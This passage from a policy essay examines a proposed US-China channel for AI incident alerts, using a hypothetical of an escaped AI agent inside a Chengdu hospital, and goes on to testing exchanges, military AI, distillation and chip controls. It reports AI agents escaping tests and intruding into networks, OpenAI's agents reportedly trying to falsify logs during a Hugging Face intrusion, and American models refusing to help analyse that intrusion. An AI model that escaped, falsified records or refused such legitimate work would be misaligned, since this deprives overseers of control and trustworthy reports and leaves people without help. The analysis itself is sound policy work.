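Somebody in China then has to answer, and Wednesday afternoon in Washington is the early hours of Thursday in Beijing. Direct lines between the two countries have failed before. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Whoever answers must also get the message to a hospital more than 1,500 kilometres away.

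A warning detailed enough to help the hospital could also put American hospitals at risk. To remove the agent, the hospital needs to know which accounts the agent has taken over and which software flaw it used. American hospitals may run the same software, and if the flaw hasn't been fixed, the warning gives Chinese intelligence a way into their systems. The officials could leave out the flaw, but then the hospital might not find the agent in time.

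Chinese officials also have to believe that it was an accident. An American spy agency caught inside a Chinese hospital's network would have reason to give the same explanation. The hospital's records may not show which it was, because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify logs during the Hugging Face intrusion, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The company's test records would be better evidence, but no agreement requires it to show them to Beijing.

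The alert therefore works only if the company notices and reports the escape, American officials send a warning, and Chinese officials receive and believe it. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of alerts would succeed.

Even a late call could be useful. Without one, Chinese investigators would find an American intrusion in a hospital's computer systems and have to guess at the motive. A list of compromised accounts would help them even if they distrusted the sender, because the hospital could check it within minutes. But the two governments have not agreed on what should happen after the call. China might expect the company to stop its tests, or the United States might expect a promise not to retaliate, and they would have to negotiate these terms during the emergency.

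The channel would have to work differently if a criminal gang downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack a hospital in Ohio. The developer cannot see what users do with their copies, so the Chinese government would have nothing to report. American officials would know about the attack first and would want to ask the developer about the model's weaknesses. A channel that carried only warnings would be little help with models that anyone can download, which are the kind China mostly makes.

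### Testing practices and military decisions

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say which practices he meant.

The exchange would add little if each side handed over documents that are already public, such as the Network's guidance on automated evaluations. Chinese officials would learn more from hearing which dangerous abilities the American government looks for before a release, who sees the results, and what result would delay a model. They could describe their own process in return. Neither side would have to reveal a weakness in a particular model, so the exchange would fall under protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the safest area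 for rivals.

Sharing the evidence behind a test score would be harder. To check an American score, Chinese testers would want to read the model's answers, but companies can also use a strong model's answers to train a competing model. The US government accuses Chinese companies of doing this. A few hundred short answers would give away little, though thousands of worked solutions to difficult programming tasks might be valuable.

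After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second commitment is narrower than the first. Under it, an AI system could decide by itself to shoot down a drone if neither side considered that a major action.

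"Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved but spends just over a second on each. Another country cannot tell from the missiles that arrive whether anyone considered the decision. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is equally hard to check, but it is easier to believe, because no leader wants to lose control of a nuclear arsenal to a machine. In a fast drone battle, by contrast, each side could gain by removing the human who slows it down.

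The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to 央视新闻's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. This could be useful in an AI emergency. If an AI agent entered a missile-warning network, for example, officers on a military line would probably understand the danger sooner than trade officials would.

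### Rivalry during the same months

Twelve days before Bessent proposed the channel, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless.

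The dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make small versions of their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distill rivals' models without permission, which reduces the lead that American companies paid for.

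The two governments were also in dispute over chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires a licence when such a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

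Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In early December, Congress was considering still stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

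Trump showed little interest in joint restraint. He rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. After the summit, he said that the United States did not want to integrate its AI development with China's and meant to keep its technological advantage, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. An alert channel is compatible with these positions because it neither slows American companies nor gives an international body power over them.

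Beijing has reasons to suspect that safety talks are a way to contain China. Bessent said in May that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, and that it would write "US best practices, US values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world", AsiaOne reported. In September, Greer kept chip controls off the agenda. Chinese officials could conclude that Washington wants them to accept American rules while it limits the computing power they need to compete. They have accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News.

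The suspicion is less justified for the agreed channel, because a duty to warn would apply equally to both countries and China would benefit from hearing about an escaped American AI agent. The suspicion would be more justified if Washington later asked China to stop releasing models that anyone can download. Such a request could be a sincere attempt to keep dangerous tools from criminals, but it would also remove the main advantage Chinese companies have abroad.

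### How much should rivals agree?

Bessent defended limited cooperation in his November speech. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, but said that they share risks and could misunderstand each other. This argument is strongest for incidents. If the United States warns China about an agent in a Chinese hospital, it loses almost none of its lead and makes retaliation less likely. Sun, the Tsinghua researcher, makes a similar argument from the Chinese side. He told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

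Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead in the AI race because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but he also says the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". A laboratory that slowed down would endanger that lead unless its American and Chinese competitors slowed down too.

David Sacks objects that the United States does not trust Chinese promises and cannot verify them. This is a serious problem for any agreement to slow down, because a hidden training run could bring a large advantage and the honest side would fall behind without knowing it. If inspectors would discover one such run in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter it, and few governments would believe a threat that severe.

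Sacks's objection is much weaker against an incident channel, because a country gains little by failing to send a warning and the recipient can check much of what a warning contains. The objection partly applies to descriptions of testing practices. American officials could compare a Chinese description with what Chinese companies publish, but they could not watch a secret test. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject some agreements and invest in verification, but not to refuse all talks.

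Xi has asked for more than alerts. At the White House he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good and to keep it under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that the two presidents wanted each country to use its strengths rather than guard against the other. A practical argument for this is that each country has evidence the other needs, since Chinese models run on computers all over the world and American agents have broken into systems abroad. For example, when American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July intrusion, the company used a Chinese model instead.

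Wang also said that fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Washington could hardly accept that while trying to preserve a lead, so broad coordination on China's terms would reopen the dispute over chips. China has nonetheless accepted the narrower arrangement. 中評社's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* reports that on September 28 a reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, that the new mechanism reflected American thinking more than Chinese. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance but that China was also willing to use the dialogue with Washington.

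Several analysts would settle for each side seeing more of what the other is doing. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was not necessary. Sacks said the presidents could create "political space" simply by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

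This approach keeps safety information out of a wider bargain. If the two governments traded alerts for chip licences, either could withhold a warning to gain leverage in a trade dispute. But the talks may never lead to anything more demanding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees value in the talks because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

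### What a third party could change

Some obstacles come from mistrust. In the example of the Chengdu hospital, American officials know that the intrusion was an accident but cannot easily convince Beijing. A third party could help by examining the company's test records in confidence and reporting whether they were consistent with an accident. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills to do this, but Chinese officials might distrust it because Britain is an American ally. By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing would more readily believe a reassurance from someone who would have warned it of a real attack. Two examiners, one chosen by each government, might be more convincing than one neutral body.

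Third parties can do less about opposed interests. The United States wants to stay ahead in AI and China wants to catch up, and both already know this. More information about Chinese progress might even lead Washington to tighten its chip controls. Other countries have some influence over how well the controls work, because the Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment and many of the rented data centres are outside the United States and China. This gives them bargaining power but does not reconcile the two sides' aims. Evidence of a grave danger could still matter if it convinced both leaders that winning the race would be worth less than they had thought.

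The remaining obstacles are technical, and outsiders can help most with these. Governments still lack reliable ways to verify a rival's training runs, and investigators may struggle, as Hugging Face did in July, to tell whose agent has broken into a network. Researchers in Canada, Singapore or elsewhere could develop methods for both problems without waiting for Washington and Beijing to trust each other.

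A third country could also help to test the channel before anyone needs it. It could invent an incident, send the details to an American company, and measure how long a warning takes to reach a hospital in China, then repeat the exercise in the other direction. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its models, and both would learn whether someone responds at night.
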